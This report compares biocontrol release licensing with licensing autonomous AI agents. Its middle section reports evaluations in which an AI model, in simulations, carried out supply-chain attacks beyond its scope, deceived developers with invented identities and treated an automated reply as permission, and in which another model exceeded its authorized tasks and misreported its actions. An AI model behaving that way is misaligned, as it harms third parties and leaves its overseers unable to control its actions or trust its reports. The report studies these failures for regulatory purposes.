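# Where biological control licensing fails as a model for authorizing autonomous AI

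## What a biological control licence approves and what it presupposes

Biological control is the use of living organisms to suppress pests and weeds. The organism, called a biological control agent or biocontrol agent, is usually an insect, a mite or a fungus. In classical biological control, researchers look for a natural enemy of the pest in the region where the pest originated, import it and release it. They want it to establish, meaning that its population sustains itself without further releases, and to spread unaided. Governments that regulate the practice require official permission first. Its name varies by country, but "release licence" is a fair general term.

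A biological control licence permits the release of an organism, such as an insect, that will act on its own, breed, cross property lines and probably never come back. Legislators are looking for ways to authorize AI systems that also act on their own, so the licence is an appealing precedent. How well it would work for AI depends on what officials can take for granted about an insect.

### A weed, a beetle and a quarantine laboratory

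Biological control's first great success came in California, as Hannah Thomasy recounts in Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* Cottony cushion scale, an Australian insect, was devastating the state's young citrus industry when Albert Koebele, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, went to Australia in 1888 and shipped home a beetle that preyed on it. The first beetles were released in an orchard near Los Angeles in April 1889, and by the end of the year the infestation was over. Some later releases harmed native species. The rosy wolfsnail, released in Hawaii as a biocontrol agent in the 1950s, drove some native snails to extinction, and weevils released to eat invasive thistles also ate native ones, including the threatened Pitcher's thistle. A handful of studies in the late 1980s and the 1990s drew attention to this harm, and governments regulated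 releases much more heavily afterwards.

Releases take longer today. Moth plant, a South American climber, has become a weed in New Zealand. Researchers there imported a beetle, *Freudeita cupripennis*, from Uruguay and recently released it to control the weed. This is an ordinary case, and most of the work in such cases happens between the import and the release.

Researchers usually begin with an insect that attacks the target weed and has no record of attacking anything else. Every other species is a non-target, and the researchers list the non-targets that matter most. These are native and commercially important plants that the insect might also use because they resemble the weed in their genetics or chemistry. The researchers then test whether the insect will eat these plants or lay eggs on them under any conditions. They do this to find out how narrow the insect's host range is, meaning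 the set of species it can live on. In the United States, testing and permitting together take between three and 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million, according to Undark.

The insect stays in quarantine during testing, partly to prevent its escape and partly because researchers may not yet know exactly what it is. The main international guidance is the *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2017), known as ISPM 3, issued under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty with over 180 parties. It allows researchers to import wild insects whose identity, host range and effects on other species are still uncertain, so that they can settle those questions inside a secure station. They should describe the station and its staff, and supply an emergency plan in case something escapes. Rearing the insects for at least one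 generation also helps rid the colony of parasites and diseases that came with them.

### From application to follow-up

ISPM 3 gives a common outline and leaves the procedure to each country. The treaty's members adopted it in 1995 and revised it in 2005. The IPPC's *Revision of ISPM 3* (2026), a May 2026 draft for a new version, describes the present text as "out of date" and its application as inconsistent. The main steps are still easy to recognize in national practice, such as England's.

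The importer begins an application by identifying the target pest and the biocontrol agent, each generally to the level of species. The importer also submits a dossier on the agent's origin, distribution, biology and confirmed hosts, and any hazard it poses to non-targets.

In England, the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 bans the release of non-native animals into the environment, which includes greenhouses. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) can license an exception if it finds no significant risk. Under Defra's guidance page for applicants, *How to apply for a licence to release non-native invertebrate and microbial…*, an application must cover the organism's potential to establish and spread, its host range, its direct and indirect effects, the benefits of releasing it, and any remaining uncertainties.

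Defra's licensing team reviews the application internally, then sends it to conservation agencies, the devolved governments and an expert committee on environmental releases. For a classical biocontrol agent, it also consults the public and, through a regional plant-protection body, its European partners. Commercial growers often use a different kind of agent, mass-produced mites and parasitic wasps that they release repeatedly. Defra skips the consultations for these because their effects are likely to be transient and limited. But if such a species could establish in the wider environment and do harm there, Defra treats it as classical and puts it through the full process, so the level of scrutiny depends on whether the release could be permanent.

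Australia's standard is stricter in its wording. A risk analysis must establish that the risk of release is "very low or negligible", according to *Biological control agents*, an undated guidance page from the Australian Department of Agriculture and Water Resources. In a quarantine facility, Australian researchers expose the insect to a list of species closely related to the target, then submit the results. The agriculture department assesses them under the Biosecurity Act 2015, and the environment department rules separately under a different statute.

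The Australian analysts also leave something out. When they assess an imported plant commodity, they estimate how likely a pest is to enter the country, establish and spread. For a biocontrol agent they make no such estimate, since entry, establishment and spread are what everyone involved is trying to bring about. They look only at off-target effects. (England does ask about spread, so this is not universal.)

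Some biologists think that regulators have become too cautious. George Heimpel of the University of Minnesota and Mark Wright of the University of Hawaii told Undark that officials should weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and Wright would also have them consider the risks of doing nothing. He gives the example of the wiliwili, a tree in Hawaii's endangered dry forests. An invasive gall wasp reached the islands in 2005 and began killing the trees. In 2008, with government approval, researchers released a second wasp whose young eat the larvae of the first, and Wright thinks the tree might be extinct by now if they had not. A standard based only on the risks of a release would leave out this benefit. The example does not justify skipping the tests, and Wright favours careful permitting, although he calls the American version "a long, convoluted, crazy process".

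A successful applicant in England receives a releaser's licence, whose conditions include criteria for choosing release sites. ISPM 3 likewise provides for limiting releases to specific areas. It also calls for authorities to keep records that let them trace released organisms back, and encourages them to tell neighbouring countries about releases that may affect those countries.

Follow-up is the loosest part of the scheme. Under ISPM 3, an authority "may" monitor what the biocontrol agent does to target and non-target species, though it must have contingency plans. Heimpel and Wright say that too little monitoring happens in the United States, and Heimpel blames a loss of funding once a pest is under control. New Zealand does better, with years of monitoring and even nationwide surveys for attacks on non-target species. An English licence usually runs for two years at first and for five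 after renewal. If the science has not changed, the holder renews by sending an email saying so, with reference specimens or confirmation of the organism's identity.

When a licence lapses, only the permission to release more insects ends. Insects already released remain in the environment, and Defra warns that eradicating them or reversing their effects can be very difficult. So nearly all the control a release licence provides has to come before the first release.

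### Why it looks like a model for AI

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that "can independently take actions to pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight". "Autonomous AI" means the same thing. People already use AI agents widely to write software, conduct business and handle everyday tasks.

An AI agent consists of a trained model and a scaffold. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run it. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies instructions, memory, tools and permissions, allowing a program that produces text to send emails or move money. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can withdraw it. If the provider publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can copy them and no one can recall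 the copies.

AI agents do resemble the beetle. People release both on purpose, and both then act without further instruction. Both may spread, the beetle by breeding and the AI agent by copying itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) defines "AI agent" to include one that another AI agent has created, "including a copy of itself". It may also be impossible to recall either the beetle or the agent, at least where the agent's weights are public.

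The licence also presupposes that the organism might do harm, an assumption that suits AI rather well. Most of ISPM 3 starts from the premise that a biocontrol agent "may be a potential pest itself". The beetle's feeding makes it useful but could also make it a nuisance, so officials want to know what else it will eat. An AI agent that can find its way around a company's computer systems to repair them raises much the same worry.

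Legal scholars have already drawn on ecology to think about AI, though not on biological control. In *Agents in a Tangled Bank* (2025), an article in the FIU Law Review, Torrance and Tomlinson argue that AI agents operate within ecosystems made up of other AI agents, people, institutions and biological ecosystems. They argue that rules for individual AI agents are therefore not enough, and that law also needs a system-level approach, for which they draw on environmental law and research into multi-agent systems. If they are right, this is a problem for using the release licence as a model for AI, because officials grant it for one organism at a time.

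Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting* (2025), come closer to licensing. Burmese pythons, probably let go by pet owners and breeders, have multiplied in the Florida Everglades and threaten native species. Stone and Stone foresee a similar problem with "Abandoned AI", meaning machines such as driverless taxis and delivery robots that keep operating after their owners have died, moved away or gone out of business. There may then be nobody to sue, just as Florida has nobody to sue over the snakes. From the law on exotic and invasive animals they take a list of measures for AI-controlled machines:

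- licences for those who invent, produce or import them
- testing and certification before they enter use
- tags on individual machines, like those on some exotic pets
- criminal penalties for abandoning them
- a bounty system, with the money set aside in advance

Florida pays a bounty of $50 for a python over four feet long, plus more for each extra foot, and $200 for an active nest.

Stone and Stone say they are not proposing a complete regulatory scheme. Their model, python law, deals with animals that hardly anyone wanted in the wild, whereas a biological control release licence covers an organism that its sponsors want there permanently.

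Other ideas for authorizing AI agents do not draw on ecology. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, reviews registration regimes for the most advanced models and for autonomous AI agents. The proposed AI AGENT Act, discussed in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, would have a US standards institute identify technical standards for authenticating AI agents to online platforms. This report compares biocontrol licensing with AI authorization to test an idea, since nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the biocontrol licence wholesale for AI.

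### The five premises

No statute or guideline lists the assumptions that make a release licence sensible to grant, but the paperwork seems to imply five.

An applicant declares one purpose for the organism, which is to suppress a named target, generally a single species. The rest of the application depends on that target. Suppressing it is the benefit, and harm is mostly what the biocontrol agent does to other species. Researchers also need to know the target to decide which plants to put on the test list.

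Officials also rely on laboratory tests to predict how insects will behave in the field. They approve a permanent release based on how some insects behaved with a limited number of plants. In Australia, where the analysis covers only off-target effects, very little else supports the decision. The field record of recent releases suggests that relying on these tests is mostly justified.

A third premise is that the organism stays contained until approval and that there is an applicant whom officials can refuse. While officials read the dossier, the beetle is held in quarantine by an identifiable applicant who wants to release it and cannot lawfully do so without permission. If officials refuse, the beetle is never released. Both conditions are needed, because a refusal achieves nothing once the insects are outside, and quarantine without a power to refuse only delays the release.

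Habitat also limits how far a biocontrol agent can spread. A beetle that feeds on one kind of plant can live only where that plant grows and the climate suits it. This is probably why Australian analysts can leave spread out of their assessment. If the host tests were right, an agent that reaches a new area will either feed on its target or starve.

Finally, a licence presupposes that the organism stays as it was when researchers tested it. ISPM 3 advises authorities to have reference specimens deposited in collections, preferably a series to allow for natural variation, and Defra asks for specimens or a confirmed identification at each renewal. These precautions make sense if a species name and a few preserved specimens are enough to show that the organism in the field is still the one described in the dossier. The same assumption makes it reasonable to extend a licence for five years on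 the basis of an email.

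## One target pest against many uses

A biocontrol licence is much easier to judge when it has a single declared target. Suppose a laboratory wants to release a weevil against one species of invasive thistle. The release has worked if the thistle becomes scarcer. Farmers whose pasture the thistle had taken over can estimate what that decline is worth to them, and officials can check later whether the thistle has declined.

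Having one target pest also keeps the test list short. An insect that evolved to eat one species of thistle is far more likely to eat another thistle than an oak, so researchers can start with the target's closest relatives, move on to more distant ones, and use a few dozen plants to represent a whole flora.

Officials can then ask whether the weevil can feed and breed on each plant on the list. The answer is sometimes unclear, and officials still have to judge how much an attack on a particular plant would matter. But everyone involved understands the question in the same way.

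The list depends on the place as well as the target. The moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* is famous in Australia for clearing prickly pear, a foreign weed there. Prickly pears are native to North America, and *Physiological and Evolutionary Changes in a Biological Control Agent During Prey Shifts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) includes the same moth among the biocontrol agents that have damaged local environments. The moth eats the same sort of plant on both continents, but its feeding is a harm in North America because people there want to keep the plant.

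### Why regulators prefer specialists

Biologists call an insect a specialist if it feeds on one species or a small group of related ones, and a generalist if it feeds on a wide range of species. Chen and colleagues write that regulators now restrict the release of most generalists, while specialists are still widely used as the environmentally safe choice.

Part of the reason is that a successful biocontrol agent uses up its own food. As the pest declines, some of the released insects turn to other prey. A strict specialist can't, so its numbers fall with the pest's. A generalist can live on other species, and because it doesn't need any one of them to survive, it may keep attacking a native insect that has already become rare. Growers can benefit because the generalist is still there when the pest returns and may attack a second pest as well, but the other species it eats are put at risk.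 Besides the cactus moth, the biocontrol agents that Chen and colleagues say have done harm include the harlequin ladybird in Europe and North America and a parasitic fly, *Compsilura concinnata*, in North America.

The cane toad is the most notorious generalist. In 1935 Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations imported about a hundred toads from Hawaii to control the cane beetle, whose grubs eat the roots of sugar cane. The bureau bred the toads and released their young in the cane fields. They did little to the beetles, ate almost anything else they could swallow, and have since spread across much of northern Australia.

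The beetle was a good target on paper, but nothing in the toad's biology limited the toad to eating it. A declared purpose protects other species only when the organism can do little else, which the preference for specialists is meant to ensure. Even a careful study of the toad's diet would have missed much of the damage, because cane toads are poisonous and some of the worst losses have been among native predators that tried to eat them, such as quolls and large monitor lizards.

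Specialism is also a matter of degree. The mealybug destroyer, an Australian ladybird, is used worldwide as a specialist predator of mealybugs. It eats quite a broad range of them, and in the laboratory it will also eat aphids, whiteflies and the eggs of moths and other ladybirds. So in practice regulators settle for an organism whose diet is narrow enough, which they can judge because they know what it is meant to eat.

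### An AI agent without a target

In November 2026 OpenAI released two new models. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Astra as a model "for your hardest projects" and Sol as one "for everyday work". These descriptions are reasonable for general-purpose products, but they would be useless on a licence application because they exclude almost no use.

People use AI agents for many different jobs. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied these uses, it had 177,000 tools to draw on, each a piece of software that an AI agent can operate. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted banks, insurers, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found companies using AI agents to write software, carry out research, arrange meetings, answer customers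 and turn submitted documents into structured records. The same underlying model can do all of these jobs.

Benefits are hard to identify without a target. Heimpel and Wright, biologists who want officials to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, can point to a particular tree that a particular wasp may have saved. The benefit of a general-purpose model is the sum of whatever its users do with it, which nobody knows in advance, and the developer can always add another promising use to the license application.

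Off-target behavior is just as hard to define for an AI agent. An agent that opens a company's payroll file is doing its job if an accountant has asked it to check the month's wages, but something has gone wrong if a colleague has asked it to fix the printer. A list of protected files couldn't separate these cases, because the file and the action are the same in both. For the weevil, a list of protected plants is enough to identify most off-target feeding.

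Testers also have no general way to order tasks by relatedness, as the thistle's family tree orders plants, so they can't try a few dozen tasks and draw conclusions about the rest. They do know that some abilities go together. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software will probably be good at exploiting them.

| | Weevil for one thistle | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make one weed scarcer | Whatever the user asks for |
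| Beneficiaries | People whose land the weed has invaded | Anyone with access, including people whose interests conflict |
| Things at risk | Native plants and crops, mostly relatives of the weed | Any system, account or person it can reach |
| What counts as a breach | Feeding or breeding on a plant other than the weed | Acting without permission, which depends on who asked and for what |

A regulator who applied the specialist rule strictly would have to refuse every general-purpose model, because these models are built to do many unrelated things. If the regulator applied it loosely and accepted "everyday work" as the target, almost nothing would count as off-target, and there would be no grounds to refuse anything. Regulators can approve the mealybug destroyer because they can choose a standard between these extremes, but there is no obvious one for a general-purpose model.

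One could object that some harms are bad whatever the purpose, so a regulator could list them without specifying a target. Developers already do something like this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the November models, covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Such a list is useful, and for help with making a biological weapon it may be nearly all a regulator needs.

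Banning a dangerous ability works less well for cybersecurity, where the dangerous ability is also the useful one. AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their research platform, and an attacker would want much the same work done. The engineers' search is acceptable because they had the right to test that system. A rule against the ability would stop them too, and a rule against using it without permission requires someone to have decided what the AI agent is permitted to do.

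### Licensing the use instead of the model

A regulator could therefore license particular uses of a model instead of the model itself. Sorting incoming insurance claims for one company, for example, has an identifiable benefit. It also has something like a list of non-targets, which would include every system and record unrelated to claims.

The European Union's AI Act already works partly in this way. The duties it imposes depend largely on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system for screening job applicants is high-risk because of what it is for. If someone puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, the Act treats that person as the provider, with a provider's duties. This is a sensible counterpart to requiring an importer to apply again before releasing the weevil against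 a different weed.

But the scheme did not cover the models themselves. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators added one during the negotiations. They could not sort these models by purpose, so they used other measures, chiefly size. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Osogami, 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*). The provider then has extra obligations, such as supplying technical documentation.

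A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments in its training data. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion such values and was trained on 15 trillion fragments, which gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the Act's threshold. The figure is a rough guide to how capable the model may be, but not to what anyone will do with it, so for general-purpose models the Act now considers capability instead of purpose.

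Automated driving offers a better example of how to limit a use. Engineers specify a driving system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. The domain might cover certain roads in one city, below a certain speed, in daylight and without snow. Outside those conditions, the system should hand over to a driver or bring the car to a safe stop. A regulator can approve a car for that domain without deciding whether it would be safe in other conditions.

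The car has only one job, though, and its sensors can usually detect darkness or snow. It is much harder to tell when an AI agent working across the internet has left its domain. Methods that judge an agent's action by the state of the world in which it acts have a related problem. Osogami points out that they have worked in simple simulated environments, but that in open-ended ones nobody can define or observe all the states that matter.

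However, software allows access controls that roads don't. A company can give an AI agent a password that opens only the claims database. Reid and colleagues describe this as ordinary good management, much like limiting an employee to the permissions a job requires. They add that an AI agent that creates others should generally pass on only some of its own permissions.

Industry seems to have reached a similar view before any licence required it. Reid and colleagues found that some companies tightly limit what their public-facing AI agents can do. Such an agent might answer customers from a handbook and decline when it can find no relevant source. Even most of the AI agent start-ups they knew of were selling tightly scoped products. A regulator could license such systems one use at a time without making companies do much differently.

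Reid and colleagues say that constraining AI agents in this way makes them less able to solve problems, and that it is not yet clear what uses flexible, highly autonomous agents have in dealings with outsiders. Consumers are less cautious about using such agents. Systems such as OpenClaw and Hermes pursue open-ended requests for private individuals, who can approve the use themselves without a compliance department. A regime that licensed each use would have to cover these people too, and they may not know in advance what they will want an agent to do.

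### Limiting how long an AI agent acts alone

Osogami proposes regulating AI agents by how autonomously they operate, regardless of their purpose, and measuring this by the sequences of actions they take. He is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, which are much more severe than the harms a biocontrol licence deals with, but the method could apply more widely.

He rejects training compute, the measure in the AI Act, because much of a modern AI agent's reasoning ability comes from computation done while it is working. Measuring that computation instead would not help much, because it is unclear where a single run begins and ends. Several people can run the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other, and an agent can store the results of one run for use in another. Actions are easier to count, because developers decide what kinds of action an agent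 can take and the agent can observe each one.

Osogami assumes that any single action is harmless in normal conditions, because developers can spot and exclude harmful ones. He treats a few actions in a row as not much riskier, but he would prohibit sequences of thousands or millions of optimized actions, because nobody can be confident that the risk remains low enough.

In its simplest form, the rule for setting the limit resembles a proof by induction. If experience has established that every sequence of up to *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk, then a sequence of *T* actions should carry low risk, and the AI agent may take *T* actions in a row on its own. The premise requires very low risk, but the conclusion is only that the risk should be low, so the limit cannot rise again until someone finds that sequences of *T* actions also carry very low risk.

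A regulator could extend an AI agent's freedom a little at a time, which is an advantage over the biocontrol licence because a beetle can't be released for a short trial.

A limit on the number of actions an AI agent may take is weak because it depends on what counts as an action. An agent that can write and run a program can pack a thousand steps into one action. If the regulator counts the program as a single action, the assumption that single actions are harmless looks doubtful, but if it counts every step, the agent will reach its limit before it has done anything useful. Running several agents side by side, each within its own limit, also looks like a way around the restriction, as it does for limits on computation.

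A count of actions also leaves out their purpose. An AI agent could use the same allowance of fifty steps to reconcile accounts or to empty them. A regulator would still need a statement of what the agent may access or change, and a way to know whether the agent complies with it.

### Whether AI agents keep to their scope

Naming a target pest for the cane toad did no good because nothing restricted the toad to that pest. A licence for one use of an AI agent could fail in the same way if it states a clear purpose but the system acts outside it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) offers some evidence on this from tests of an OpenAI model shortly before its public release.

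AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and recorded whether it attacked anything outside the exercise. The institute looked especially for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. Everything was simulated, so no real system was at risk. AISI also turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour to see what the model would attempt without them.

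GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. In its attempts, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

Vague instructions have been a problem, but stricter ones did not always keep Astra within bounds. After an earlier AISI exercise in which AI agents acted outside their bounds, OpenAI noted that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the open internet. For the Astra tests, AISI also tried a stricter wording that confined the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated targets on the internet. This is a problem for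 licensing because a use licence consists mostly of a carefully written scope.

Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the earlier models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on an AI agent stopping to check with a person, including a limit on consecutive actions, because stopping helps only if whoever answers has read the question.

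The attacks do partly support Osogami's interest in sequences of actions. Developers open accounts, comment on reviews and contribute code every day, so a regulator who judged those steps one at a time might see little wrong until the malicious code arrived.

There are good reasons not to treat 29.2% as the rate at which Astra would attack real systems. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation, which could have made it more reckless or more careful. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concludes only that the model could possibly attempt such things outside a simulation.

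OpenAI's own results seem to suggest the opposite. OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding product, OpenAI recorded roughly half as many flags for the more serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what such results can establish.

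Both sets of results could well be right. OpenAI looked at a large number of internal coding tasks, while AISI looked at security exercises in which previous models had already gone wrong and breaking into systems is part of the assignment. A model could improve on the coding tasks and get worse on the security exercises. If so, whether Astra stays within its scope depends on the task, much as whether a beetle is safe depends on the country.

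This is quite a good argument for licensing individual uses. A regulator might reasonably approve Astra for routine coding and refuse it for unsupervised security testing, which a single decision about the whole model would not allow. But if good behaviour in one use is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, somebody has to test each use separately, without the shortcut biologists get from starting with the thistle's relatives.

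OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not, partly on these grounds. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that in some of them the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

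So a general-purpose model can be held to a standard of scope, and refused for falling short of it, even though it has no target. OpenAI needed to know only what it had authorized in each test and whether the model had stuck to that, without listing everything the model might be for. A regulator could probably use the same method, although the standard in this case was OpenAI's own. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later.

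The shelved model had also improved in a way customers want. It was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it would also carry on without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an AI agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

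Biocontrol regulators face a milder version of this choice. If they reject a generalist, they may lose a predator that would have survived years when the target pest was scarce, but a weevil that eats only the target thistle can still be very effective against it. An AI agent that stops whenever it meets an access restriction is safer but less useful, and its developer has a commercial reason to make it test whether it can get past the restriction.

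## How host-range testing works and how well it predicts

A few dozen test plants can represent a whole flora only if the plants most at risk from the insect are relatives of the target weed. People have been releasing insects against weeds for more than 150 years, so biologists can check how often the tests were right.

### Choosing the plants

*Can genomic signatures guide the selection of host-specific agents for weed biological control?* (Kumaran and Raghu, 2024) describes the steps an insect must complete to live on a plant. The insect must find the right habitat, find the plant, and accept it as food or as a place to lay eggs, and its young must be able to grow up there. It searches by sight and smell, relies on taste to accept the plant, and needs enzymes that break down the plant's toxins to survive on it. A specialist's senses and enzymes suit the chemistry of its host. Related plants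 have usually inherited similar chemistry, so they are the most likely to suit the insect too.

In 1974, A. J. Wapshere turned this reasoning into a procedure called the centrifugal phylogenetic method. Researchers first test plants in the weed's own genus, then in its tribe (a group of related genera), its family and other families, until they find the limits of what the insect will use. If the insect refuses every plant they test at one degree of relatedness to the weed, more distantly related plants are unlikely to suit it.

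By the time Pakistan considered releasing *Listronotus setosipennis*, a South American weevil that bores into the stems of the weed parthenium, researchers had already tested it on 73 species and cultivars in Australia, 52 in South Africa and 36 in Ethiopia. *The Host Range and Risk Assessment of the Stem-Boring Weevil, Listronotus setosipennis* (Weyl, Rehman and Ali, 2021) reports that these tests altogether covered 151 species from 27 families. Pakistan has 758 species in the daisy family, to which parthenium belongs, but Weyl and colleagues tested only 22 species and cultivars because the earlier work had covered so much of the family tree. Ten of the 22 were varieties of sunflower, a crop in the same tribe as parthenium.

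Researchers can use the method to work out which plants are most at risk, but not which ones people care about. Until about 1960, they either did no host testing or checked only that an insect would leave crops alone. Over the next three decades they tested more of the target weed's relatives, but usually ones from the region the weed came from. They began to regularly include plants native to the country where they meant to release the insect only around 1990.

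### No-choice, choice and open-field tests

An insect's fundamental host range is the set of plants on which it can feed and develop in the laboratory. Its realized host range, the plants it uses in the field, is usually smaller. Officials want to know the realized range, but quarantine tests mostly measure the fundamental range.

In a no-choice test, researchers shut the insect in with a single plant. Weyl and colleagues caged five pairs of weevils with one flowering plant for five days, then dissected the plant and counted the eggs under a microscope. The weevils laid an average of 185.5 eggs on parthenium and between 5.4 and 20.6 on the sunflower varieties. They laid none on the other plants tested.

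The researchers then tied parthenium flowers containing weevil eggs to the stems of sunflowers, to see whether the young could survive there. Seven of the ten varieties produced no adults. On the other three, 360 eggs produced six adults, while 240 eggs on parthenium produced 103.

According to Paynter's *To release or not to release?*, no-choice tests identify the fundamental host range with almost complete reliability but often exaggerate the danger. A caged insect doesn't have to find the plant, and it may accept food it would pass over outdoors. The ragwort flea beetle can develop on *Senecio wairauensis*, a plant native to New Zealand. Researchers released it there in 1983 anyway, and later surveys found no sign that it attacked the native plant. If officials had relied on the no-choice test alone, New Zealand would have lost what Paynter calls a highly successful programme.

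Choice tests offer the insect the target weed alongside the test plant. They are meant to be more natural, but they can make an insect look safer than it is. In 1985 researchers tested a seed-feeding beetle, *Bruchidius villosus*, a candidate for release against Scotch broom in New Zealand. They offered it tree lucerne, a fodder crop, only alongside broom, and it ignored the tree lucerne. In 1999, twelve years after its release, people found the beetle emerging from tree lucerne seeds. Tree lucerne flowers before broom in New Zealand, so beetles that come out of hibernation early have no broom flowers to choose.

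The timing may be only part of the explanation. When researchers repeated the tests in 2001 and 2002, beetles from New Zealand and from the original British site both laid eggs on tree lucerne even with broom present, so the beetle had not acquired a new host since its release. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) points out that the first test used fewer beetles and only two replicates. Those beetles had also been living on broom alone beforehand.

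Open-field tests come closest to natural conditions. Researchers plant the test species outdoors in the insect's native range and let the insect find them. But the target weed can still distract the insect from plants it would otherwise attack, and the work is slow and expensive. Some countries refuse permission to grow foreign test plants, and others have the wrong climate for them. Many of New Zealand's native clematis species, for instance, do badly in Britain.

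Records of what an insect eats in its native range are a cheaper source of evidence. Three beetles considered for release against nightshades in South Africa developed on aubergine in the laboratory, but nobody had recorded them as aubergine pests in their native range. South Africa released them. One, *Leptinotarsa texana*, is now abundant and heavily damages its target, and Hinz and colleagues know of only one attack on aubergines, in a private patch.

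Such surveys have to be thorough, though. Australia released a sap-sucking bug, *Aconophora compressa*, against lantana in 1995, and it also attacked fiddlewood, a popular ornamental tree. Later surveys in Mexico, where the bug comes from, found it living on fiddlewood at low density. If anyone had known this earlier, fiddlewood would probably have been on the test list.

### Turning test results into a score

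Rejecting every insect that can develop on a valued plant would exclude many safe ones, so the degree of development matters. Paynter compared how well insects did on test plants with how well they did on their targets:

relative performance = performance on the test plant ÷ performance on the target weed

Performance might be measured by the percentage of larvae that survive or the number of eggs laid. Multiplying the two scores, each relative to the target plant, gives a combined score. If an insect lays a tenth as many eggs on a test plant as on the target, and its larvae survive half as well, the combined score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

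The Pakistani results give a real example, since Weyl and colleagues multiplied egg-laying by survival in the same way. For S-278, the sunflower variety on which the young weevils survived best:

- egg-laying: 5.4 ÷ 185.5 ≈ 0.029
- survival: 2.5% ÷ 42.9% ≈ 0.058
- combined score: 0.029 × 0.058 ≈ 0.0017

To find out what score should cause concern, Paynter reviewed the test results for 23 biocontrol agents released in New Zealand. In 38 insect-plant pairs, the insect could develop on the non-target plant in the laboratory. He then used published records and new field surveys to find out which of these plants the insects attacked in the field. They attacked no plant with a combined score below 0.33. For larval survival alone, the lowest score of any plant they attacked was about 0.34. Paynter and colleagues published the approach in 2015.

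On this measure, the sunflower score is about one two-hundredth of the threshold for concern, but that threshold is based on New Zealand's insects and plants, so it can only be a rough guide for Pakistan.

Egg-laying alone was a poor predictor. Some insects attacked plants on which they had laid only 14% as many eggs as on the target in no-choice tests, or 6% in choice tests. The misleading choice tests involved seed-feeders, such as the broom beetle, which may emerge when their usual seeds are unavailable. *Data Diving Provides Pearls of Wisdom*, an article from Landcare Research, the New Zealand institute where Paynter developed the score, reports that choice tests also showed a threshold once he excluded these insects.

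A threshold also makes small tests more useful. If 80% of larvae survive on the weed, a relative survival score of 0.34 means that about 27% survive on the test plant. If each larva's fate is independent, ten larvae would all die on such a plant about 4% of the time (0.73¹⁰). Ten deaths out of ten are therefore fairly good evidence that the plant is below the threshold, but poor evidence that no larva could ever survive on it. If the true survival rate were 2%, all ten would still die about four times in five.

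New Zealand's regulators have used the score to approve *Chrysolina abchasica*, a leaf beetle for controlling the weedy shrub tutsan. The beetle can develop on native relatives of tutsan, but its scores on them were well below the threshold. Researchers could not run a field test in Georgia, where the beetle comes from, because they were unable to import and grow the native plants there.

The threshold still warrants some caution because Paynter derived it from the same 38 pairs that it separates so cleanly, and he notes that some of the data were poor. Landcare Research's *A prototype tool for calculating relative performance risk scores* describes the score as one of a range of tools, with a larger international dataset in preparation to check its reliability.

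### The record of 457 biocontrol agents

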